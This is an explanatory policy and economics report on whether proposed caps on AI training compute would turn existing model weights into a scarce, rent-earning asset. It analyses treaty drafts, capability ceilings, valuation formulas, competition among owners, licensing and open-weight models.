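# Would a cap on AI training compute turn existing model weights into a scarce, rent-earning asset?

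## How a training-compute cap treats models that already exist

A training-compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation anyone may use to train a single AI model. So far such caps exist only as proposals, most of them from people who fear that ever larger models will escape human control. Governments have already used amounts of computation in AI rules to pick out models for closer attention. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites the EU AI Act and a former US executive order as examples. A cap would go further by forbidding training above the limit.

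When a cap took effect, many models would already exist, and some might be larger than any model a developer could lawfully build afterwards. Those models might become valuable property, as taxi licences did in cities that froze their number, and firms might then buy one another to get them. Whether this could happen depends first on how the cap treats models built before it.

### Weights, training and FLOP

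Almost all notable AI systems today are neural networks. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), a Future of Life Institute essay that argues for stopping short of superhuman AI, describes a neural network as a structure of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the network's score on some task, and leaves the developer with a very large file of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough chips can run the model. Making another copy costs almost nothing, so any shortage of weights has to come from secrecy or law.

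Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the developer trains a network to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data, which produces a base model. Post-training then adapts the base model to follow instructions, reason or act. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes post-training as drawing out abilities the model already gained in pretraining, through fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or prompting.

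Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic. (FLOPS, with a capital S, measures speed in operations per second.) According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, perform 10^22 FLOP in around a week. At the same speed, they would need about two years for 10^24 FLOP and some two thousand years for 10^27.

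Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download and run, and nobody can recall the copies afterward. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, found that almost half of the large models in its data up to 2024 had open weights. Most of these took between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP to train, less than the largest proprietary models.

### Two kinds of income from a model

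A firm that owns a good model already earns money from it without a cap. As a baseline for what a cap would add, suppose a firm spends $300 million training a model, then earns $150 million a year from it after paying for chips, electricity and staff. Two years later, rivals have trained models that are as good or better, prices fall, and the $150 million a year disappears. The model has earned $300 million above its running costs, which, ignoring interest, equals what it cost to train. This income is a quasi-rent. It looks like pure profit if you count only the running costs, but the firm would not have trained the model without expecting it.

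Suppose a cap takes effect just as the model goes on sale, and rivals cannot lawfully produce a match until the end of the fifth year. The firm then continues to collect $150 million a year in years three, four and five. This extra $450 million does not repay any investment. The firm collects it because the law has stopped others from adding supply, which makes it a scarcity rent.

A buyer of the weights would pay for the extra income in advance. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, with each payment made at the end of its year, the three extra payments have a capitalised value of about $308 million on the day the model goes on sale. If the protection lasted three years instead of five, only one extra payment would remain, worth about $113 million. If a second firm owned an equally good model and the two competed on price, the extra income might fall to zero even with the cap in place.

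Large profits at an AI firm after a cap would prove very little on their own, because the cap accounts only for the profit that rivals would have taken away if they had been free to train.

### Aguirre's cap and its bookkeeping

Aguirre wants hard limits on computation for training models and for running them. The appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* give an example with limits of 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP per second (roughly the top speed of 100,000 H100 chips) for running. In the example, the US government first asks companies to stop any new training run that might exceed the limit. An international agency later takes over and can raise the limit if that proves safe or lower it to compensate for better algorithms.

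The cap affects older models mainly through Aguirre's way of counting compute, which includes all the computation that went into a model. A fine-tuned model's total includes the compute used to train its base model, to fine-tune it, and to prepare the data. A distilled model's total also includes the training compute of the larger model whose outputs it learned from. Discarded failed trials do not count. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, a developer whose base model took 9 × 10^26 FLOP has 10^26 left for all later improvements to it, and cannot reset the count by distilling it into a smaller model.

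Aguirre sorts AI systems into risk tiers. Any model above either limit falls into the top tier, where nobody may train or deploy it until an international agreement lifts the cap. The tiers contain no exception for models that predate the rule. This omission may be harmless at 10^27 FLOP, since there may be no existing model above that limit. But if the agency lowered the limit, a model that its owner had trained lawfully and was selling could become illegal to run.

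### The draft treaty of Scher and colleagues

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, drafted a treaty, with commentary, for a coalition that the United States and China would lead. Article IV bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and may use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission.

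The agreement has a separate rule for existing models. Article II counts any training of an AI created before the agreement took effect as post-training, and Article IV limits each post-training run to 10^23 FLOP. People may keep using the old models, including those trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, of which there were between 50 and 100 in mid-2025. The commentary explains that many of these models would have open weights, so governments could not stop people from running them but could stop people from modifying them heavily.

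That reason applies only to open weights, but the permission also covers closed models. The training rules don't require the owner of a secret model to switch it off, and the paper lists continued access to current AI among its aims. The draft also refers to models "created" before the agreement, so unreleased models qualify too. This matters more than it did in 2025. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, the AI company Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had three unreleased internal models, dating from August, September and November of that year. All three would be exempt under the draft's wording.

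Articles II and IV of the treaty limit each post-training run but, unlike Aguirre's accounting, have no rule for adding successive runs together. An owner might therefore try to improve an old model in many steps of just under 10^23 FLOP each, though the inspectors could refuse any step above 10^22 FLOP. The treaty's technical agency could also authorise larger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

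Scher and colleagues wrote the exemption with the models of 2025 in mind. Elsewhere in the paper, they argue that governments would also have to control the use of any model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, or that could automate much of AI research. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's newest models have shown transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. Someone who applied the paper's reasoning in late 2026 might well decide that the best existing models should not be exempt.

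### Where the limits fall among real models

The largest training run known to Epoch AI by mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Aguirre's limit is twice that, and the draft treaty's limit is 1/500 of it. Epoch AI also reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace it doubles about every five months, so developers would soon reach Aguirre's limit.

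These placements rest on incomplete data. Few developers publish their training compute, and Epoch AI counts only publicly announced models whose compute it can estimate. It warns that the true number of published models could easily be four times its projections for thresholds well below the frontier, such as 10^23 FLOP.

Training compute is also a poor guide to a model's quality. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and in many cases far less. He said these included models that had advanced the frontier of capability.

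| Training compute (FLOP) | What lies there |
|---|---|
| 10^22 | Scher and colleagues: runs above this need approval |
| 10^23 | Scher and colleagues: limit on each post-training run of an existing model |
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues: limit on new training |
| 3 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model |
| 5 × 10^24 | gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI |
| Below 10^26 | Most Claude models released in 2026 |
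| 5 × 10^26 | Grok 4, the largest known run |
| 10^27 | Aguirre: limit on training, base model included |

### Four places to put a cap

A cap set above the training compute of every existing model would still let competitors match those models. Aguirre's figure is that high, unless a secret training run has already passed it. Anyone with the money, chips and skill would be allowed to train a model with as much compute as Grok 4, or twice as much. The owners of today's models would still earn quasi-rents. They might earn them for somewhat longer, because no rival could get far ahead, but rivals could still catch up.

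A cap exactly at the frontier does little for the incumbents either. A newcomer may use as much compute as the largest existing model did, and because it starts later, with better algorithms, it should get a better model. Aguirre's accounting, which counts post-training towards the cap, would even favour the newcomer. An existing model at the cap has no allowance left for post-training, while a newcomer can plan how to divide its allowance between the two stages. Chips and skilled people may well be scarce under this cap, as they already are without one.

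A cap can make weights scarce in only one of the four arrangements, where it lies below the frontier and existing models are exempt, as in the draft treaty. Nobody may then train another model of the exempted size, so the law fixes the stock. Even so, models trained under the cap may catch up as algorithms improve, and the exempted models may have so many owners, or so many free copies, that competition holds prices down.

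An exemption for a very large existing model is worth little if smaller, lawful models can do the same work. Under a 10^26 FLOP cap with an exemption for existing models, nobody could lawfully train Grok 4 again at its original scale, but a rival with methods as efficient as Anthropic's could still lawfully build the equal of most Claude models of 2026. At 10^24 FLOP, the exemption would cover far more models, including ones that were only near the state of the art in 2025.

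The limit on post-training affects which of the exempted weights would be worth most. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), observed that OpenAI's figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. Nearly all of the company's progress over that period came from post-training and the shift to models that reason. Under the draft treaty, an owner could attempt such improvements only in runs of 10^23 FLOP or less. It is hard to say how restrictive that would be, because developers rarely publish how much compute they use for post-training. But a model that already reasoned and acted well when the cap took effect would probably be worth more than a larger base model whose post-training had barely begun. Any firm that expected a cap would therefore have reason to speed up its post-training.

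If the cap lies below the frontier and the law also bans the use of larger models, their owners cannot lawfully earn anything from the weights. They lose the quasi-rent and any chance of a scarcity rent. The firm in the example above, shut down after one year, would never recover half of its $300 million. The best lawful models would be those under the cap, and anyone may train more of them. A banned model would keep some value because governments might one day lift the cap, a possibility that Aguirre leaves open. For models with open weights, the ban might also fail in practice, which is why Scher and colleagues did not propose one.

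Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to be able to revise a threshold quickly, because better algorithms make any fixed number out of date. If existing models are exempt, lowering the cap would keep new lawful models weak and so protect the lead of the exempted ones, although it may also enlarge the exempted group by adding models trained with an amount of compute between the new limit and the old one. Under Aguirre's tiers, lowering the cap would take the models between the two limits off the market.

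### A ceiling on capability instead

In November 2026 OpenAI's Pachocki proposed a different kind of ceiling. Developers would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross them only after reaching a stated milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text held back from its training, and lower is better. In the OpenAI record that Pachocki published on 22 November, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Groundbreaking results in mathematics began to appear with a model at about 0.76.

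Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, addressed this in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026). They want limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They did not give a number for any limit.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's own curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he objected that perplexity takes no account of reinforcement learning. By his figures, which IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports in Chinese, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower, and so better, pretraining loss (log-perplexity) than its o3 model, at 0.876 against 0.902, but scores lower on Anthropic's index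 of general capability, at 137 against 149. A limit on perplexity would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also expects that developers could game the measure and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. He would rather combine several checks, including benchmarks of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors inside the companies.

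Under a compute cap, better algorithms let a newcomer do more with the permitted compute, so an exempted model's lead shrinks. A ceiling on capability itself would prevent this, because a new model that matched an exempted one would be over the limit, however little compute it had used. An exemption from such a ceiling could therefore hold its value for as long as the ceiling stood.

Pachocki proposes no such exemption and has little need for one, because his limits appear to lie beyond present models. He expects the next transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, and every developer could still catch up with what exists now. The limits would also be commitments by developers, so a firm that had not signed could ignore them. Unlike the draft treaty, a limit on perplexity alone would leave post-training unrestricted, so the owner of an old base model could keep improving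 it for as long as reinforcement learning produced gains.

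## The case that a cap would make existing weights scarce and valuable

Suppose a government puts the cap below the frontier and exempts the models that already exist, as the draft treaty would. The argument for expecting scarcity rents then goes like this:

1. Nobody may lawfully train another model of the exempted size, so the supply of such models stops growing.
2. Customers still want what the models do.
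3. New models stop overtaking the exempted ones, or take much longer to do it.
4. Weights that used to lose most of their value within a year or two keep earning, and their price rises accordingly.

The fixed supply follows from the wording of the law. The rest of the case relies on claims about markets, parts of which economists, investors and critics of regulation have argued, usually about other rules. The final step, that a ban on new supply would raise the price of existing weights, is an inference from what they wrote.

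### Why models age quickly, and what a cap would change

AI models currently lose their value quickly. Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus for its November 2026 stock market listing that more than 80 per cent of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The price of processing text with AI has fallen by 97 per cent since the end of 2024. Even the leading developers are only months ahead of their competitors. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that this had probably erased much of a lead of several months, as quoted in Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*.

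The 80 per cent figure slightly overstates the problem for Anthropic, because some of those customers switched from an old Claude model to a newer one. In those cases the old weights lost value, but Anthropic kept the customer.

The closest economists have come to the claim about weights is Marty and Warin (2025), *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI*. They argue that the industry's decisive asset is the capacity to produce frontier weights, which requires huge amounts of data and computation and is controlled by a few firms in a few countries. Producing the weights is a large one-time expense, while using them afterwards is comparatively cheap. Marty and Warin assume an uncapped market, where data centres stay valuable and each set of weights soon becomes outdated. Under a cap below the frontier, even the largest data centre could not lawfully produce another frontier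 model, so the scarce asset would be the frontier weights that already existed. Marty and Warin do not take this step, but it follows fairly naturally from their account.

They also report an opposing view, that synthetic data and better algorithms let smaller developers get around these barriers. A cap would give developers a strong reason to try, since it would allow only small, efficient new models.

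Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, a Brookings Institution working paper, described similar costs. They expected a few firms to dominate the frontier and many to compete fiercely behind it. They wrote that an early leader's advantage depends on how fast the technology changes and how fast the market grows. A cap would slow technical change, which should help the leader. But if technical change is slow and the market grows fast, they thought a leader could stay ahead only by spending heavily on products, marketing and distribution. Some of an exempted model's income would therefore be a return on that spending, and a buyer of the weights alone wouldn't get it.

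Customers might keep paying for models that had stopped improving. In the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026), analysts said that current models could keep serving customers during a pause, and one of them, Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis, expected growth to slow only slightly. Aguirre quotes a much bolder estimate from Michael Webb, an economist formerly at DeepMind, who thought that GPT-4 and its contemporaries were already enough for 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth", even if nobody ever trained a larger model.

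Webb assumed that developers would remain free to fine-tune those models, but the draft treaty would restrict fine-tuning. He was also talking about growth in the whole economy, and the models' owners might capture little of it.

### The charge that incumbents want this

Many people already believe that AI companies would profit from regulation. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* cites policy analyst Adam Thierer's view that incumbents often write the rules meant to restrain them. Lawmakers who lack expertise turn to the firms for advice, and end up with guardrails that "double as moats". Vipra and Korinek warned in 2023 that AI companies might lobby for rules that raise barriers to entry, such as rules on computational power. Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told the Los Angeles Times that Anthropic and OpenAI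 had grown large enough to shape regulation and so "prevent competition". Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, called their pleas for a slowdown self-serving.

These critics describe different mechanisms, and a cap would not trigger all of them. Vipra and Korinek's main worry was the cost of compliance, which a large firm can spread over more sales. A start-up that trains small models would spend very little on complying with a ceiling it never approaches. Burry's argument applies better to a cap. According to Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S*, he argues that Chinese and open-source developers are eroding the American leaders' advantage, and that a slowdown would make it harder for them to close the gap. This holds only if the slowdown also binds the challengers, since they would catch up sooner if only the leaders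 slowed down.

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without similar constraints. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concluded that the company would admit outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, then cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards.

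A firm would talk this way whether it wanted to hold its rivals back or feared its own technology and did not want to be the only one to stop. Tom's Guide points out that Burry's charge is an allegation, and that Anthropic had been warning about catastrophic risks for years before it had shares to sell.

A company seeking scarcity rents should want a cap below its own best model, with an exemption for that model. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has proposed one. OpenAI's suggested limits appear to lie above present models, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. The proposal that most favors owners of existing weights is the draft treaty, which comes from a non-profit with no frontier model to sell. The companies' proposals are therefore weak evidence that they are seeking this rent, though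 they might still defend it once they had it.

### What the weights would be worth

A buyer of exempted weights would want to know how long the income will last. A simple formula gives the present value of an income that shrinks over time and might stop altogether:

V = π / (r + δ + λ)

V is the value of the weights today, and π is the yearly rent (income above running costs) when the cap takes effect. The discount rate is r, δ (delta) is the yearly rate at which the model loses its advantage, and λ (lambda) is the yearly chance that the government repeals the cap.

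The formula adds up all future income. After t years, the yearly rent has shrunk to π × e^(−δt), the cap has survived with probability e^(−λt), and a dollar received then is worth e^(−rt) dollars today. Multiplying the three and summing over all future time gives π / (r + δ + λ). A 10 per cent yearly chance of repeal therefore lowers the price as much as an extra 10 per cent yearly loss of advantage.

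Because these rates are continuous, a δ of 100 per cent leaves 37 per cent of the income after one year and 14 per cent after two, which is roughly how fast a model's income falls today. A δ of 15 per cent leaves nearly half after five years.

In this example, where all the inputs are hypothetical, a model has a π of $2 billion and an r of 10 per cent. Without a cap, δ is 100 per cent and λ is zero because there is no cap to repeal, so V is 2 / 1.10, or about $1.8 billion. If a cap lowers δ to 15 per cent and λ is 10 per cent, V is 2 / 0.35, or about $5.7 billion. The price roughly triples, although the model earns no more on the first day than it would without the cap. The owner would have had $1.8 billion of that value anyway, as a quasi-rent, and the cap accounts for the other $3.9 billion.

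| Illustrative case (π = $2 billion, r = 10%) | δ | λ | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 100% | 0% | $1.8 billion |
| Cap | 15% | 10% | $5.7 billion |
| Cap, rivals catch up faster | 50% | 10% | $2.9 billion |
| Cap, repeal very likely | 15% | 50% | $2.7 billion |
| Cap, repeal less likely | 15% | 5% | $6.7 billion |
| Cap, rivals catch up slower | 5% | 10% | $8.0 billion |

Most of the premium on existing weights disappears if rivals catch up quickly or if nobody expects the cap to last. A cap that the government seems likely to drop within two years would raise the price of weights only a little.

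The formula slightly understates the weights' value because it assumes that all income stops on the day the cap is repealed. In practice, rivals would need time to train something better, and the weights would still earn income as an ordinary ageing model. Allowing for this raises the value from $5.7 billion to about $6.2 billion. Growing demand would raise it more. If the market for the model's services grew by 10 per cent a year, subtracting that rate from the denominator would make V $8 billion.

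The example also holds the rent, π, at $2 billion, and the value of the weights, V, is proportional to π. If other owners of exempted models cut their prices until the rent fell to $200 million, the weights would be worth about $570 million, well below their value without a cap under the original assumptions.

### Why owners would defend the cap

An owner can't do much about the discount rate, but can try to influence the law. In the example, halving the yearly chance of repeal from 10 to 5 per cent adds almost $1 billion to the value of the weights. If lobbying achieved that, the owner would profit as long as it cost less than the added value.

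The owner would also gain from tighter rules for everyone else. If regulators lowered the cap to offset better algorithms, and δ fell from 15 to 5 per cent as a result, the weights would be worth another $2.3 billion. Owners of exempted models would then support the regulators for financial reasons unrelated to safety, and would probably keep supporting them even if the original danger had passed.

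The difficulty would remain even if the owner sold the weights. A buyer who paid $5.7 billion would earn only a normal return, because the seller would already have taken the windfall. Repealing the cap would then wipe out most of the buyer's investment. Late buyers of taxi medallions were in the same position, and governments find it hard to take away something that people have paid for in good faith.

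All this assumes that the owner does better with the cap than without it, which is far from obvious for frontier companies.

### The growth an owner would give up

Without a cap, these companies expect to sell better models next year and the year after, and their investors have already paid for that expectation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. Even on the unrealistic assumption that the models cost nothing to run, so that all revenue was rent, Anthropic's existing models would be worth about $192 billion at the rates in the capped example, which add up to 35 per cent. The company was seeking a valuation of around $1 trillion. To justify that valuation on their own at those rates, the existing models would need to earn about $350 billion a year.

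Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* calculates that Anthropic's revenue would rise about fivefold in a year, to close to $350 billion, if it kept growing at 50 per cent a quarter, roughly its latest pace. The column doubts that such growth can last. So far each new version of Claude has driven the company's sales. Under a cap, growth would have to come from selling the same models, or modest improvements on them, to more people.

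Anthropic has also made promises that depend on several years of rapid growth. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts its long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion, with about half due by the end of 2030. Anthropic must pay under the contracts it cannot cancel whether or not it uses the computing power (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*). Under a training cap, it could still use the chips to run models, but it would have to find a great deal of extra demand for the models it already had.

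On the other hand, growth is expensive, and a cap would save the firm some of the expense. Go back to the illustrative model, and suppose that without a cap its owner could bring out a successor every year, each worth $1.8 billion at launch. If each successor costs $1.3 billion to develop, the owner makes about $500 million a year from the race, and at a 10 per cent discount rate that prospect is worth about $5 billion. The cap adds $3.9 billion to the old weights and takes away $5 billion, so the owner loses. If each successor costs $1.6 billion, the prospect is worth only about $2 billion, and the owner gains. (This assumes that the firm can sell nothing new under the cap, which is too pessimistic.)

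So "incumbents" may be too broad a category, since a firm that expects to win the race has the most to lose from a cap. The firms with the most to gain are those with an excellent model today but poor prospects of building the next one, and those that must spend nearly everything they earn to avoid falling behind. Anthropic seems both to hope to win and to fear falling behind. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, its core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. A cap that bound every firm would block this plan, but it would also remove much of the threat from rivals.

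Aguirre thinks the loss of growth is smaller than it looks. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he predicts that AI would still be "an enormous industry" under compute caps, because training and running smaller models would need huge numbers of chips. Companies would spend their money on making small models better, more varied and more specialised instead of making models bigger, and there would probably be more room for start-ups than now. He adds that he can't see why a venture capitalist would oppose limits, given that companies with superhuman AI would swallow the start-ups.

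This is a reasonable answer to the fear that a cap would end the AI business, but it is much less reassuring for owners of old weights. If thousands of engineers turn to improving small, lawful models, those models will catch up with the exempted ones sooner, and δ will rise. Aguirre also has his own, higher cap in mind, which would give old weights no protection.

### How investors reacted to talk of a slowdown

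Investors had two occasions in the autumn of 2026 to put a price on slower AI development, and the results point in opposite directions.

On 12 September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow the improvement of its models, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed. When markets opened on the 14th, an index of chip companies fell by 6 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry's biggest names sound the alarm*. Ipek Ozkardeskaya, an analyst at the bank Swissquote, asked who would pay for all the infrastructure if the race slowed, since the leases, debts and power contracts would remain. The argument about lost growth would predict the fall in chip shares, because chip makers sell the hardware needed for growth and own almost no frontier weights.

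Shares in companies with a stake in the models themselves are harder to interpret. SoftBank, a large shareholder in OpenAI, lost 11 per cent. But Sam Altman had just said that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026, which was bad news for SoftBank regardless of the pace of research. Amazon, which owns part of Anthropic, fell by a little over 1.4 per cent, about as much as the wider technology market, and most of Amazon's business has nothing to do with Claude.

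The other occasion was 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and called for a law that could block the training of models above certain capability thresholds. The shares closed 15.9 per cent higher, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A believer in scarcity rents might take this as proof that investors welcome limits.

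This is weak evidence. Tech Trenches notes that the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close that day, which forced index funds to buy the shares whatever they thought of the essay. The delay was also short, and Amodei repeated that he considered stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. Nothing he proposed would have stopped a rival from training a model as good as the ones Anthropic was already selling, so investors had no scarcity to price in.

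## The case that rival owners and free models would compete the rent away

Copying a model costs almost nothing. According to The Signal (2026), a daily AI newsletter, Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight model ever released when the Chinese company Moonshot AI published its weights in July 2026, and it was a download of about 594 gigabytes. Closed models are also files, and their owners can load them onto as many chips as they can rent.

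A training cap would therefore limit how many firms own a strong model, but not how much each can sell. Any owner with enough chips could serve every customer in the world. The $2 billion a year in the previous section's example depends on the owners not competing very hard for the same customers.

### What more owners do to profit

The usual starting point is a model that the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838. In it, each firm decides how much to sell, given what the others sell, and the price settles at the level at which customers buy the total.

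In a simple model, the price exceeds running costs by a margin of 1 − Q, where Q is the total amount sold. The units are chosen so that the keenest customer would pay a margin of 1, and customers would take 1 unit in total if the margin were zero. An owner who sells q earns q(1 − Q). Selling a little more brings in the margin on the extra units but lowers the price of everything the owner already sells. These effects balance when 1 − Q = q. With n equal owners, Q = nq, so each sells 1/(n + 1) at a margin of 1/(n + 1) and earns 1/(n + 1)².

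| Equal owners | Profit of each | Profit of all together | Value of one owner's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | $5.7 billion |
| 2 | 0.111 | 0.222 | $2.5 billion |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.139 | $0.63 billion |
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.083 | $0.19 billion |

The last column assumes that a sole owner would earn the $2 billion a year from the earlier example, and keeps the same 35 per cent for discounting, lost advantage and repeal.

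A second owner reduces total profit by only 11 per cent, but anyone buying a set of weights gets one owner's share, which falls by more than half. With ten owners, total profit is a third of what a single owner would earn, and each set of weights is worth about a thirtieth of what it would be worth if it were the only one.

Competition removes more of the rent if two owners have identical models and compete by announcing prices. If one charges more than its running costs, the other can charge slightly less and take all the customers. The first owner then has the same incentive, and the undercutting continues until the price only covers running costs, so even two owners are enough to remove the entire rent.

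Which version is more realistic depends partly on how quickly owners can get more chips. An owner whose chips are all busy gains nothing by undercutting its rivals, because it can't serve the customers it would win. Firms that must commit to data centres years ahead look more like the firms in Cournot's model. The price war is more realistic if owners can rent more chips whenever they need them.

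Although Vipra and Korinek expected the high cost of training to push the frontier towards natural monopoly, that cost won't drive out even the weaker owners of exempted models, because they have already paid it. An owner will keep selling as long as the price covers the cost of running the model and the service around it.

Real models are not identical, however, and this raises their owners' profits. Suppose each sale lowers the rival's price by half as much as it lowers the seller's own. Two owners then earn 0.16 each if they compete on quantity, compared with 0.111 if their models were identical, and 0.148 each if they compete on price, compared with zero.

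Customers seem to treat AI models as different products. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied usage data from Microsoft's Azure cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models. No single model led in every kind of work. When Anthropic released a new Sonnet model, most of its customers came from older Sonnets, and other companies' models lost little. This looks more like a market of partial substitutes than one in which identical products compete on price.

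### Why owners might create their own competitors

There may later be more sellers than there were owners when the cap began, because an owner could license a copy of its weights to another firm for a fixed fee. Whether an owner would want to do this depends on whether it already has a rival.

If a sole owner licenses one competitor, the owner's profit falls from 0.25 to 0.111, a loss of 0.139. The competitor also earns 0.111, so it would pay at most that much for the licence. The owner would be worse off and should refuse.

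Now suppose there are two owners, each earning 0.111. If one of them licenses a third seller, its profit from sales falls by 0.049 to 0.0625, but it can charge the new seller a fee of up to 0.0625, which more than covers the loss. The other owner also loses 0.049 but receives no fee.

Arora and Fosfuri (1999), in *Licensing the Market for Technology*, developed this argument to explain why technology firms so often license their potential competitors. If each of N firms earns a profit of π(N), and a licensor can charge the licensee everything the licence is worth, granting a licence changes the licensor's income by 2π(N + 1) − π(N). With the profits above, a sole owner loses 0.028 by licensing, while one of two owners gains 0.014.

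Both owners have the same incentive to license. If each licenses one newcomer, four sellers earn 0.04 apiece, and each owner ends up with 0.08 including the fee from its licensee, down from 0.111 before anyone licensed. But an owner that didn't license while its rival did would get only 0.0625, so neither can protect itself by abstaining.

This licensing has no obvious stopping point. In this simple model, each owner always does best with one more seller on its side than the other owner has, and they can't both achieve that. They would keep licensing until the cost of making the deals exceeded the fees. In principle, a market with two owners could become crowded without anyone training a new model.

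Arora and Fosfuri report that in the chemical industry, Union Carbide, Himont and Mobil competed to sell licences for making polypropylene, a common plastic. Critics complained that Union Carbide licensed so generously that it reduced profits across the industry, including its own. In a later study of chemical firms, Fosfuri (2006) again argued that rivalry between technology holders makes them license more aggressively.

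This argument is weaker than it looks for AI models. A licensee with the same weights competes most directly with the firm that licensed them, so licensing becomes less attractive as the owners' models become more different. In the example where the two models were half as close, an owner that licensed a third firm would lose 0.086 of its own profit and collect at most 0.074, so it would do better to refuse. Arora and Fosfuri found the same tendency in their fuller model, and that large, established producers have the least to gain from licensing. A research laboratory with few customers of its own has much less to lose by licensing.

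Licensing a closed model also puts its secrecy at risk, because each licensee that receives a copy is another place from which it could leak. A chemical firm can publish its process in a patent and still sue anyone who uses it without a licence, whereas a closed model's owner relies largely on keeping the file secret.

AI companies already let others sell their models, but on terms that avoid price competition. In September 2025, customers could buy Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, Amazon or Google at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it. An exempted owner would presumably want the same arrangement, and could have it unless a rival owner competed on price.

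### How a free model limits the price of a better one

An owner also has to compete with free models, which anyone can use without paying a licence fee. Suppose a company would pay up to $10 to have a closed, exempted model do a job, and up to $9 to have a free model do it slightly worse. Running either model costs 50 cents. Many firms can host the free model, so competition keeps its price near 50 cents, and the company comes out $8.50 ahead by using it. The closed model's owner has to match that gain to win the job, so it can charge at most $1.50.

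The owner's margin is therefore $1. If customers had no free model or other alternative, the owner could charge the full $10 and make $9.50. More generally, the highest margin is the extra value of the better model minus any extra cost of running it.

A free model removes most of a closed model's rent wherever it is nearly good enough for the job, even if the closed model is better. If the free model can't do the job at all, it doesn't limit what the closed model's owner can charge.

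So the size of the gap matters, and it is currently small. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, compared with about three months in a 2025 analysis. The gap was larger in cyber security, at six to seven months.

Under a cap, the owner of a closed model might hold its four-month lead over free models for years, depending on how fast lawful new models catch up. The scarcity rent would be what customers pay for that lead. The owner would keep collecting it without spending money to stay ahead. The lead could be worth a great deal for finding software flaws, but it would be worth almost nothing for translating a menu.

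Demirer and colleagues found this kind of variation in demand. Programmers bought models close to the frontier, while customers who wanted translation or role-play mostly chose much weaker ones. Even customers at the 90th percentile used models well below the best available. Owners of frontier weights already can't collect a rent from a large part of the market, because those customers don't think frontier quality is worth the money.

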